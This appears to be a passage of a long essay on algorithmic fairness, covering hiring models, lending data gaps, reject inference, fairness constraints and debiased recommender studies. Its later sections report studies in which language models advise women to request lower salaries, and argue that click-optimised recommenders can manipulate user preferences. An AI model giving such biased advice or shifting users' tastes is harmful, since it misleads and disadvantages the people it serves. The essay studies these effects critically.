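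A hiring model can reproduce the gap that Sears attributed to women's lack of interest, without anyone making that argument. Suppose 1,000 people apply to Sears and 100 get commission jobs, in the proportions the agency reported. Then 27 of the 610 women and 73 of the 390 men are hired. A model that predicts who was hired from sex alone gives women a score of 0.044 and men a score of 0.187. The ratio is 0.24, the same as the interest ratio, because both are the women's hiring rate divided by the men's. Sears had to defend this difference with witnesses and surveys, and a judge had to explain why he believed them. When a developer's model learns the difference from training data, nobody has to say whether it reflects women's interest, their qualifications or the employer's refusal to hire them.

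If a recruiter then uses the scores to choose whom to interview, women who want the job are less likely to get an interview because of whatever caused the gap. The recruiter could easily ask applicants whether they want commission work, and their answers would be much better evidence of interest than their sex.

The standard example comes from Amazon, whose engineers began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the programs had learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the programs ignore these terms but could not rule out that they would use other terms in the same way, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said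 its recruiters had never used the programs to evaluate candidates.

A shortage of women in the data does not by itself produce a penalty, although people often explain this result that way. If the company had hired 100 of 1,000 men and 10 of 100 women, both groups would have a hiring rate of 10 per cent, and the word "women's" would not predict who was hired. A penalty could arise if women who applied had been hired less often, or if the programs judged applicants suitable because their résumés resembled those of the mostly male existing staff. The Reuters report does not establish which happened.

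Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two kinds of screening model using a large American firm's recruitment records. A conventional model, trained to predict who would be hired, picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the firm's own screeners chose, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The other model gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, which tends to help people from groups the firm has rarely interviewed. Its candidates were also more likely to be hired than the screeners' choices, and they were more diverse. The study measured success by whether the same firm hired the candidate, so it cannot establish that the firm's judgements were fair. It does show that a model can pass over good candidates simply because the employer has had little chance to learn about people like them. Some general-purpose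 language models, by contrast, favour women or minority candidates when they compare résumés.

Employers could at least expose the hidden claim about interest by comparing a model's average scores for men and women with the same relevant qualifications, and asking what difference in interest would justify the gap. If men score four times as high, someone should have to explain why men would be four times as likely to want the job, or what else accounts for the difference.

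An employer that claims women were not interested would also have to address its own influence on their interest. The Supreme Court recognised in *Teamsters* that the make-up of a workforce can itself discourage people from applying. If a model keeps the number of women in a job low and fewer women then apply, the employer cannot say that their lack of interest had nothing to do with its decisions.

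## Lending and the people who never applied

A lender's records are less complete than an employer's, which can at least show whom the employer turned away. The label in lending data is usually whether someone repaid, so it exists only for people who received a loan.

In a hypothetical group of 100 business owners who need a loan, 20 don't apply because they expect a refusal. The bank refuses 30 of the 80 who do apply, and 45 of the 50 borrowers repay. A model that predicts repayment is therefore trained on those 50 borrowers, 90 per cent of whom repaid. The bank has applications but no repayment outcomes for the 30 owners it refused, and it has no data on the 20 who didn't apply.

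A larger sample would not fill these gaps, because people's decisions produced them. The bank chose whom to refuse, and the owners decided whether to apply partly by guessing what the bank would do. The economist Tullio Jappelli warned in 1990 that lenders may therefore screen applicants differently than they would if discouraged borrowers also applied.

### Discouraged borrowers

The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* draws on a late-2025 survey of 6,525 American firms with fewer than 500 employees. Sixty per cent had applied for financing in the previous year. Of those that had not, 63 per cent did not need it and 10 per cent were discouraged, meaning they expected a refusal. Discouraged firms were thus 4 per cent of all firms, compared with 13 per cent that applied and received nothing.

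Discouragement varies widely by race. In *Addressing The Capital Gap*, the National Bankers Association, which works with minority-owned banks, reports from the same survey that discouragement was the main reason for 32 per cent of the Black-owned firms that did not apply, 21 per cent of the Hispanic-owned ones and 8 per cent of the White-owned ones. Judging by the sample sizes in the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026), Black-owned firms were somewhat more likely to apply. Discouragement was therefore the main reason that roughly 11 per cent of all Black-owned firms and 3 per cent of all White-owned firms did not apply.

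These figures do not measure discrimination, because the survey did not use a random sample and minority-owned firms were more often young, small or unprofitable. Most discouraged firms cited weak finances as a reason to expect refusal. About a quarter cited an earlier refusal, and about a quarter thought lenders did not finance businesses like theirs.

They also don't measure adapted wants, another of the five histories, because a discouraged owner still wants the loan. If an owner stopped wanting to borrow after years of watching banks refuse her neighbours, she would probably tell the survey that she was averse to debt, as 17 per cent of non-applicants did, or that she didn't need the money.

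Discouragement also varies between countries. *Discouraged Borrowers* (Riding, Legendre and colleagues, 2025) found very little discouragement in four surveys of Canadian firms between 2011 and 2021, and no statistically identifiable difference between the sexes. In the United States, *Who Needs Credit and Who Gets Credit?* (Cole, 2010) found that discouraged firms outnumbered refused ones by more than two to one in surveys from 1993, 1998 and 2003. The 2025 figures show the reverse, but they do not establish that discouragement has fallen, because Cole counted loan applications over three years and the newer survey counts many kinds of financing over one year.

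### How many would have been approved?

Researchers cannot observe whether a lender would have approved someone who never applied, so they fit a model of approval to applicants and use it to predict the result for non-applicants.

Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimates that 44 per cent of discouraged American consumers would have got a credit card if they had applied. Rostamkalaei, Riding and Saridakis (2024), in *Does financial knowledge affect borrower discouragement among various social categories?*, used American household surveys from 2017 to 2022 and estimated that between 27 and 39 per cent would have received credit, depending on the cutoff they set for the predicted chance of approval. When they added people's own reports of their credit scores, the range fell to between 9 and 24 per cent. Jappelli, using data from 1983, had concluded that most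 discouraged borrowers would have been refused.

If the consumer estimates also held for the 20 discouraged business owners, between two and nine of them would have got a loan. The higher estimates may be too optimistic. They assume that a discouraged person has the same prospects as an applicant with the same recorded characteristics, but some people don't apply because a bank employee has already advised them not to. The estimates fall once credit scores are included, which suggests that discouraged borrowers differ from applicants in ways the other data don't show.

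Ladeira attributes much of the mistaken discouragement to old information. Discouraged people who would probably have been approved were about 6 percentage points more likely than similar successful applicants to have gone more than two years without checking their credit, or never to have checked it. In April 2020 the three main American credit bureaus began to offer free credit reports weekly instead of yearly. Ladeira's measure of outdated information then fell by 10 percentage points among less financially sophisticated households, relative to the rest. The pandemic began at almost the same time, which complicates the comparison, and people who check their reports may still not apply. Still, free reports can reach people who are absent from a lender's data.

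The two studies disagree about race. Ladeira finds no remaining racial difference in discouragement from applying among people who believe they have similar credit scores. Rostamkalaei and colleagues find that Black and Hispanic respondents were still more likely to be discouraged after adjusting for self-reported scores. If Ladeira is right, credit scores explain the racial difference in who decides to apply, but the scores may themselves reflect earlier refusals.

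*Dynamic Discouraged Borrowers* (2022) argues that being denied credit can discourage a firm from applying again. An owner who appears in the data as a refused applicant one year may then be missing from it the next.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders sometimes try to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. In the cheapest version, they train a model on approved borrowers, use it to guess whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and add the guesses to the training data. These guesses provide no new evidence about any applicant.

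Extrapolating from approved borrowers to refused applicants can also go badly wrong. For example, a loan officer might talk to 100 applicants with identical files and approve 50, of whom 45 repay. Only 30 of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid, because the officer noticed something that is not in the files. A model trained on the approved borrowers gives all 100 applicants a 90 per cent chance of repaying, but the true figure is 75 per cent. If the officer had instead refused good applicants out of prejudice, the model's estimate could be too low, and the data on approved borrowers would look the same.

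Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for evidence beyond approved loans. To study mortgages, they linked the anonymized credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and lender records.

Their first method uses a refused mortgage applicant's payments on another debt, such as a car loan, to estimate how she would have handled the mortgage. Those payments are a reasonable guide because the two kinds of default were highly correlated among people who had both loans. The method provides no information about refused applicants who have no other debts.

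The second comparison uses the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to meet the credit needs of their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination. If a bank normally approves 60 of 100 applicants and 3 default, but approves 65 before an examination and 4 default, then the five extra borrowers have a default rate of 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the usual borrowers. This estimates the default rate of people the bank would ordinarily have only just refused. It gives little information about those far below the cut-off, and neither comparison includes people who never applied for a mortgage.

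### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson used these methods and found that a widely used credit score predicts default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They measured its performance by the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who does not. On this measure, the score performed 7 to 9 per cent worse for these groups.

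Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and giving minority borrowers more weight, but neither did much to narrow the gap in accuracy. The main problem was the credit reports. Many people in these groups have thin files, which record only a few loans or a few years of history. Differences in what the reports contained explained about half of that gap.

A noisy score need not be biased against anyone to keep good applicants out. When a signal is unreliable, a sensible lender relies less on it and more on the average for the group:

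estimate = average + *w* × (score − average)

Here *w* is the signal's reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, each averaging 70, and a loan requires an estimate of 80. An applicant with a score of 90 and a reliability of 0.75 gets an estimate of 85 and is approved. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores, which would reduce *w* in this example to about 0.38. A minority applicant with the same score of 90 would then get an estimate of about 78 and be refused.

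The effect depends on the cut-off. If a loan required only 60, noise would help applicants with bad scores by pulling their estimates up towards 70. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were already worth lending to.

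Thin credit files also perpetuate themselves, since a person who is refused a loan can't use it to build a record of repayment. The missing history is itself a historical bias, and it can make a group whose parents were shut out of credit look like uncertain risks even to an unprejudiced lender with a well-built model.

### Lending below the cut-off

A bank may need to add to these records by lending to some people it would otherwise refuse. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2022) shows that if a bank learns only from applicants above its cut-off, it will overestimate the typical scores of both people who repay and people who default, and that further lending under the same policy does not remove the error.

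Accepting refused applicants at random would correct the estimates eventually, but some of the loans would go to people who are almost certain to default. Bounded exploration adds a floor, below which the bank never lends. It works as follows:

1. The bank estimates how scores are distributed among people who default, and sets its usual cut-off.
2. It picks a reference point in that distribution, such as the 60th percentile, and places the floor so that half of the defaulters between floor and cut-off should score below the reference point.
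3. It approves everyone above the cut-off and a random fraction of those between the floor and the cut-off.
4. If more than half of the defaulters in that range turn out to score above the reference point, the estimate was too low and the bank raises it. If fewer do, the bank lowers it.

With *F* for the share of defaulters estimated to score below a given point, the floor satisfies

*F*(floor) = 2*F*(reference) − *F*(cut-off)

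If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile and the reference point is at the 60th, the floor is at the 40th. Moving the reference point to the 70th raises the floor to the 60th, which makes the loans safer but slows learning.

The loans can still be expensive. If a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, a loan to someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying loses half a unit on average. Making 100 of these loans would cancel the profit from 100 loans to people with a 90 per cent chance. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that exploring further below the cut-off led to fewer mistakes overall but more of the serious ones.

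The proof that the estimates converge on the truth assumes that each distribution has a single peak and that the bank is missing only one fact about it, such as its average. Convergence also takes many applicants. In a test on census data, the estimate for high-earning non-white people was still wrong at the end because the data contained only 1,080 of them. The method may therefore work most slowly for the groups that most need it. A fairness constraint that raises a group's approvals slows it further by leaving fewer people between the floor and the cut-off. However, the extra approvals are also a form of exploration.

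Exploration cannot help the 20 owners who never applied, because the bank can only choose among applicants. It might indirectly keep people from giving up by reducing refusals, but Yang and colleagues do not model the decision to apply.

### How extra loans can lower a group's scores

A default on these loans also hurts the borrower by damaging her credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults, so lending changes the average score of her group. They ask whether a fairness constraint leaves that average higher or lower after one round of loans.

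The following numbers are invented. Repaying adds 50 points to a score and defaulting takes away 100. For someone who repays with probability *p*, a loan changes the score on average by

50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 100

which is positive if *p* is above two thirds. The bank's expected profit, at 1 unit per repayment and 4 per default, is 5*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. People between these two thresholds would gain from loans that the bank does not want to make.

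In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 40 per cent chance. Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends only to the first 20. Under demographic parity, it has to match the approval rate of a favoured group, and we can assume it does so without cutting the favoured group's loans.

| Favoured group's approval rate | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in group's average score | Bank's profit on these loans |
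|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 18 | 2 | +7 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 32 | 8 | +8 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 32 | −8 | −80 |

A moderate constraint helps the group slightly, because the extra loans go to people between the thresholds. A strict constraint lowers the group's average score, even though more of its members get loans and most of them repay. Equal opportunity can also lower the average score. Fifty-six of the 100 would repay if given a loan, so a rule requiring lenders to approve 86 per cent of them also leads to about 80 loans.

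Liu and colleagues show that either constraint can raise or lower a group's average score, depending on the distribution of scores and how far the constraint moves the bank from its preferred policy. A bank that only maximises profit does not lower the average as long as its own threshold is the stricter one, as it is here.

The result changes if the bank has underestimated the group. If the 60 people at the bottom would in fact repay 70 per cent of the time, making 80 loans would raise the average score by 10 points instead of lowering it by 8. Liu and colleagues also find that constraints do better when scores understate a group's ability to repay. A regulator therefore cannot judge a constraint without some idea of whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the records don't show this.

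### Ability to repay and access to credit

Reject inference, fuller credit files and bounded exploration all keep the lender's standard that a loan should go to someone likely enough to repay it, and try to apply it to people whose ability to repay doesn't show in the records. A lender could adopt all three methods without changing its view of who deserves credit, and it might profit in the long run. The methods would not help people whom past discrimination has left less able to repay, because even an accurate record would reflect the effects of that discrimination.

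Demographic parity in approvals uses a different standard, equal access to credit, which doesn't require showing that the refused applicants would have repaid. Its defenders do have to explain why a loan is the right remedy for people who probably can't repay it, and who should cover the losses. These questions also bear on US rules about disparate impact in credit. In the table, equal access at the 80 per cent rate costs the bank 80 units and leaves 32 borrowers in default. A grant, or a smaller loan on easier terms, might help those borrowers more.

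Liu and colleagues also consider the effect on borrowers, but they measure it with the credit score, which was designed for lenders. If a loan kept a shop open for two more years before the owner defaulted, she might think it was worth the damage to her score, while another owner might wish the bank had refused her.

People's preferences are less useful as a guide here than in hiring, because every applicant in the example wants the loan, including those with a 40 per cent chance of repaying. They are more useful for discouraged borrowers. Helping those who would qualify to apply gets them the credit they want and meets the lender's own standard. But urging everyone to apply could harm those who wouldn't qualify, since a formal application usually lowers a credit score slightly, even if the lender refuses. Ladeira notes that checking one's own credit report doesn't lower the score, so a lender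 that wanted to reach discouraged borrowers could tell them their chances before they apply.

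## Recommendations where users prefer the biased system

In the lending examples, every applicant wanted the loan. Recommender systems, which suggest films, courses or jobs, raise a harder problem. Their labels usually record the user's own choices, such as clicks and likes, and users may prefer suggestions that follow old patterns to ones a developer has corrected.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022), tested this with a system that recommends college majors.

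### Removing a gender direction

Their data covered 16,619 Facebook users, 60 per cent of them women, who had listed a major and "liked" pages about books, films, brands and other topics. A first model learned to predict the likes and in the process gave each user an embedding, which is a list of 100 numbers. Users with similar tastes had similar embeddings. A second model predicted majors from the embeddings.

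The first model had no data on anyone's sex, but men and women like different pages, so the embeddings still carried information about it. To remove this, Wang and colleagues took the average embedding of the women, *f*, and of the men, *m*, and calculated the direction from one to the other:

*b* = (*f* − *m*) / ‖*f* − *m*‖

Dividing by the length ‖*f* − *m*‖ gives *b* a length of 1. They then replaced each user's embedding *p* with

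*p′* = *p* − (*p* · *b*) *b*

The product *p* · *b* measures how far the user's embedding lies along the gender direction. The formula subtracts that component and keeps the rest.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for interest in fashion pages and one for interest in puzzles. If the average woman is at (0.8, 0.5) and the average man is at (0.2, 0.5), the gender direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction moves a user at (0.9, 0.7) to (0, 0.7) and moves both averages to (0, 0.5).

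The second model now treats men and women as having the same average tastes, which amounts to the WAE assumption with interests as the construct. This happens whether women's interest in fashion was a response to restricted options or would have existed anyway. The method also discards every individual's interest in fashion, including that of a man who would love to study textile design.

The comparison system, which Wang and colleagues call gender-aware, skipped this step. It had separate models for men and women, each trained only on the majors of people of that sex.

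Before showing either system to students, Wang and colleagues tested how well each predicted the majors of other Facebook users. They scored each system's top three suggestions from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right major appeared nearer the top. The debiased system scored 0.0050 and the gender-aware one 0.0009, which they took as a sign that the correction made the system more accurate as well as fairer. But there were 1,380 majors, and if each user had listed one of them, three random guesses would score about 0.0015 on average. Both systems were very poor at predicting majors, and the gender-aware one did no better than chance.

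### What the students accepted

The experiment involved 202 students at an American university. They said how much they liked 48 well-known items, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and received three recommended majors. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned men and women to one of the two systems. The few students who did not identify as a man or a woman always got the debiased system.

Students said whether they would consider each major as a future career. A yes counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and a no as 0. The mean score was 0.279 for the debiased system and 0.372 for the gender-aware one (*p* < 0.01).

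Students also said whether they thought men or women dominated each field. Mean acceptance was 0.23 for majors they associated with the other sex, 0.364 for those they associated with their own, and 0.342 for the rest, mostly majors where the student did not know which sex dominated. Students therefore seem to have avoided fields dominated by the other sex more than they sought out fields dominated by their own.

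Yet most of the students rejected gender stereotypes when asked. Only 5.5 per cent disagreed that stereotypes in career selection are undesirable because they limit people's development, and only 2 per cent agreed that they would not want a career dominated by the other sex. Going by these answers, the students should have preferred the debiased system, but their responses to actual recommendations favoured the biased one.

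Wang and colleagues suspect that people give survey answers that make them look good, but the answers may also be sincere. A woman can believe that stereotypes do harm and still not want to be the only woman in her class. In Baber's terms, she might most prefer a mixed engineering course, which no recommender can offer her. Her choice would then be a sensible response to engineering courses as they are, and her objection to stereotypes would be a reason to change them.

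### How much the aversion explains

Wang and colleagues suggest that aversion to fields dominated by the other sex partly explains why students liked the debiased system less. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), a longer report on the same experiment, give figures that make it possible to estimate how large this part is. Majors that students associated with the other sex made up 25 per cent of the debiased system's recommendations and 15 per cent of the gender-aware system's. If the extra 10 per cent replaced majors associated with the student's own sex, they would have lowered mean acceptance by

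0.10 × (0.364 − 0.23) ≈ 0.013

The whole gap between the systems was 0.093, so the aversion accounts for only about a seventh of it.

Another change to the debiased system may explain more of the students' preference. The second model scored each major by adding a constant, which was higher for common majors, to a part that depended on the user's embedding. Wang and colleagues dropped the constant from the debiased system to stop it from favouring popular majors, but kept it in the gender-aware one. The list included majors declared by as few as three Facebook users. Students may have turned down some of the debiased system's suggestions because the majors were obscure, regardless of their association with men or women.

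The sample was also badly suited to the question. Only 18.3 per cent of the students, or about 37 people, said they were open to suggestions about their major, and a quarter were already graduate students. For most participants, a no may have meant that they had already chosen a major.

The 2023 paper also reports that the aversion came almost entirely from men, which changes how the experiment bears on adaptive preferences. Men's mean acceptance was 0.145 for majors they associated with women and 0.467 for those they associated with men. Women accepted both kinds about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that women may be drawn to men's fields because those fields tend to offer better pay and status.

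This experiment is therefore poor evidence that women had stopped wanting male-dominated majors. It also suggests that the gender-aware system served some women badly. The system recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, although women were about as willing to consider fields they saw as male as fields they saw as female. Its average acceptance was higher, but it withheld options that some women might have taken.

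### The German replication

Krause, Göritz and Gratz, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), repeated the experiment with a better design in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (2025). They criticise the original for comparing systems that differed in more than the debiasing. Besides the missing popularity term, the debiased system was trained on data from both sexes, which gave it 67 per cent more data than the model for women. They also criticise the measure of fairness, the gap between men's and women's average scores. Multiplying every score by a positive number below one would shrink this gap without changing anyone's recommendations.

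Krause and colleagues recommended adult education courses from a catalogue of 100. Without correction, a course's average rank for women differed from its average rank for men by 3.8 places. Subtracting a gender direction worked only moderately well, reducing the difference to 2.2 places, while their own method reduced it to 1.4. Their method adds two constants to each course's score, one for women and one for men, which capture the part of the course's appeal that is associated with the user's sex. After training, the developer sets both constants to zero. The two systems are otherwise the same, including the popularity term.

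The analysis included answers from 762 people, about half of them women. On average, participants again rated the biased system higher, but this time the preference came from the women. Men slightly preferred the debiased system, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The replication supports the average result but makes it harder to explain. In the American study men avoided fields they associated with the other sex, while in the German study women preferred the biased system. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies measured somewhat different things and the German courses were not tied to particular jobs. Krause and colleagues also note that 74 per cent of the people in their training data were women. Women may have liked the biased system because it had more data on people like them. If so, men might prefer it if most of the data came from men.

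It is also less clear that anything needed correcting. When the catalogue's course on baking a vegan Black Forest cherry cake was among the options, 38 per cent of women chose it, compared with 9 per cent of men. Correcting for this difference means showing the course to fewer women and more men. Perhaps upbringing produced the difference, but nobody has kept men out of cake-baking classes the way employers kept women out of well-paid jobs. If no restriction caused the difference, the correction gives people worse suggestions without repairing any injustice.

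Krause and colleagues also tested whether an explanation would help users accept debiased recommendations. In a follow-up to the American study, 20 of the students had rated explaining bias and fairness as the best way to persuade them, giving it 4.2 out of 5. In the German study, half of the participants read a short text saying that such systems tend to repeat stereotypes and that this one had removed them. The text had no significant effect on their ratings. A longer or clearer text might work better, but people's predictions of what would persuade them were not reliable here.

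### How recommendations change tastes

Both experiments measured preferences at a single moment. In ordinary use, a recommender influences what people choose and then learns from those choices. The 2026 review *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that helps cause the outcome it predicts.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would click on a listing for a well-paid job if they saw it. A system shows it to all the men but only 40 of the women. It then records 50 clicks from men and 20 from women, matching the 50/20 record, although both groups are equally interested. A developer can correct for this by dividing clicks by the number of people who saw the listing, which gives 0.5 for both sexes. Krause and colleagues use this kind of ratio to measure how much a course appeals to each group.

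The remedy fails if not seeing the listing changes what people want. Thirty of the 60 women who never saw it would have clicked. If ten of them lose interest because they come to see the job as a man's job, showing the listing to everyone will produce 50 clicks from men and 40 from women, and the ratio for women will fall to 0.4. That ratio correctly measures women's present interest, which the system has helped to lower.

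There is some experimental evidence for the first part of this process. Krause and colleagues describe a study by Kay and others of image searches for different careers. The search engine exaggerated stereotypes about who does which job, and people rated stereotypical results more highly. The proportion of men and women in the pictures also changed people's estimates of the real proportion in the occupation. In the American experiment, students were less willing to consider fields they associated with the other sex. Together, the findings suggest how biased pictures could change career choices, but neither study followed the same people from the pictures to a choice. The first measured a change in people's beliefs about an occupation, which may not affect whether they want to enter it.

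*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period creates an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, and that even systems that optimise over a short period can shift those preferences in undesirable ways. Elster's objection to utilitarianism was that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Judging a recommender only by its click rate has a similar defect, because the system can improve its score by making users easier to please.

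### Job advertisements and the price of attention

Advertising systems can also show men and women different ads for reasons other than either group's tastes. Krause and colleagues describe research in which systems recommended highly paid jobs to men more often because they kept costs down and women were more expensive to reach with advertising.

Suppose it costs 1 euro to show a job advertisement to a man and 1.50 euros to show it to a woman. An employer with 100 euros who wants as many viewers as possible reaches 100 men and no women. Showing it to equal numbers would reach 40 men and 40 women, which is 20 fewer viewers. The unequal result doesn't depend on any data about who is interested in the job. But if the employer then counts applications, it may conclude that women were not interested.

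Other differences in delivery may follow past behaviour more closely. The 2023 paper on college majors cites a finding that Facebook was much more likely to deliver bodybuilding advertisements to men and cosmetics advertisements to women. Many users may be content with that, but someone who never receives a job advertisement can't easily find out that others received it.

### Advice on pay

Language models can influence choices more directly, since people ask them what to do. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request at the start of a negotiation. The questions covered junior and senior posts in five fields and were otherwise identical, except that some stated the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers asked each version 30 times.

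In several cases the models advised women to ask for substantially less pay than men. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But only 40 of the 400 compared men with women, so the total does not measure bias by sex alone. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that a chatbot with memory may have stored a user's sex from earlier conversations, so its advice could be biased even if she doesn't mention her sex when she asks about pay.

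A larger study found the same pattern in newer models. Born, Curhan and Bowles, in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), sent 80,000 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, indicating the candidate's sex only through a first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men than for equally qualified women. The average difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

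The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work, parental leave and flexible hours for women, and to stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly each item matched the traditional role of breadwinner or carer. The items the models ranked higher for women were mostly the ones respondents associated with carers (correlation −0.71).

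Born and colleagues point out that the prompts said nothing about the candidate's family or preferences. Predicting what she wants from the average for women is statistical discrimination, even if women do care more about flexibility on average. They add that preferences depend partly on workplaces and expectations about childcare, and cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when people were reminded of the long-term cost in pay. That finding suggests that part of the original difference came from overlooking the cost, which an adviser could point out.

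The defence is weaker still for salaries. A woman might prefer flexible hours to a higher salary, but that does not explain why she should ask for less than a man would for the same job. A better defence would be that employers sometimes penalise women who ask for more, so a lower request is safer. The model would be advising her to make the best of a bad situation, as Baber thinks Jayamma did at the brick kiln. But a good adviser would tell the woman about the risk and let her decide whether to take it. If a model gives her a lower figure without explaining why, she doesn't know that a man would have received a higher one.

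Neither study observed what users did with the advice, so its effect on actual pay is unknown. The size of the bias also depends on the model and the task. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as hiring managers and set salaries themselves. Most set lower salaries for women than for men, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not. The gap across all industries was under 3 cents on the dollar.

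### Can users' approval justify a recommender?

If participants prefer the biased system, its developers can defend it by saying that it gives people what they want. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that this defence lacks a coherent foundation. On the usual account, recommenders estimate users' preferences and use them to find items that are good for those users. This assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck object that research on recommenders has no consistent theory of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies loosely on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has undermined.

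The defence assumes that users' choices reveal their preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off. The experiments with majors and courses cast doubt on the first assumption, since a student might decline a recommendation because he dislikes the subject, fears being the only man in the room, or is about to graduate. Adaptive preferences cast doubt on the second, because a woman may sincerely prefer a major only because others seemed closed to her. The standard tests of recommenders detect neither problem because, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes, they mostly treat users' behaviour as a true measure of their satisfaction.

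Some philosophers still think that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a life go well. Fumagalli answers a range of objections to that view in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Even if he is right, a developer relying on the theory would have to show that clicks reveal informed preferences, and a click on one of three suggestions is weak evidence of that.

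The main reply to critics of preference-based systems is that overriding users' tastes is paternalistic. The American students were adults, and most had already chosen a major. Wang and colleagues nevertheless propose ways to "nudge" people into accepting debiased recommendations, and describe the students' reluctance as a bias to overcome. Some of the students had good reasons for their reluctance that the researchers did not record. A man can reasonably avoid a field because it pays badly, and someone three years into a degree could lose a lot by switching.

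This reply is convincing against a system that hides what people ask for. It is a less convincing defence of the gender-aware system, which also didn't rely only on the user's own taste. It left computer science off a woman's list because of what other women had studied. The language models did the same when they put parental leave near the top for a candidate who had never mentioned children. Respecting a woman's individual preferences would require asking her what she wants, which both kinds of system could do.

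Some of the proposed nudges are also harmless. Telling a student what a field pays, or that she has the right strengths for it, gives her facts she can use as she likes. In the follow-up survey, students were fairly positive about hearing how a career could benefit them personally (3.85 out of 5) and more positive about a system suggesting an unfamiliar subject as a minor (4.1). They were less keen on success stories about people of their own sex. One student objected that such stories make the under-represented group look like an anomaly.

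A recommender with three places on its list can also both follow users' tastes and correct them. On the American figures, a list of three majors that students associate with their own sex would have a mean acceptance of 0.364. Replacing one of them with a major associated with the other sex would lower the mean to about 0.32. That is a modest drop in exchange for showing people an option they might not have considered and are free to ignore. For women there might be almost no drop, since they accepted both kinds of major about equally in that study.

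Someone still has to decide how many places to use in this way and which options deserve them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that even a method that adds up everyone's preferences leaves such choices to designers, including what people get to vote on. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, in *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), object to designers making these choices and argue that a system meant to do social good should take its goals from the people it will affect.

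## Standards set by developers

The designers of a recommender can hardly avoid noticing that they decide what people see. Other developers often set a corrective standard through choices that look technical. When they choose a label, such as cost or illness in the American health model, they decide what the model should predict correctly. Choosing between equalised odds and demographic parity also means choosing between the assumptions "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) and "we're all equal" (WAE).

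Developers also choose the reference population. Stinson recounts a 2020 dispute about a program that sharpens blurry photographs, which had turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the program had been trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that training it on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He was probably right, but someone chose the training pictures, and neither a mostly white collection nor a Senegalese one is neutral.

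Sometimes the standard developers choose is a simple rule, such as alphabetical order. Stinson reports that in 2020, Toronto-area school boards filled their online classes alphabetically and then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The names were correct, so better data would not have prevented the delay.

### Average accuracy is a standard too

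A developer who wants to avoid such judgements may maximise average accuracy, but this still weights each group by its share of the data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and the developer can choose between two models.

| Model | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority | Average over people | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
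| B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

Model A is 0.2 points better when averaged over people, although it is 25 points worse for the minority. Counting every person equally is a reasonable principle, but the developer has to defend it against the alternative.

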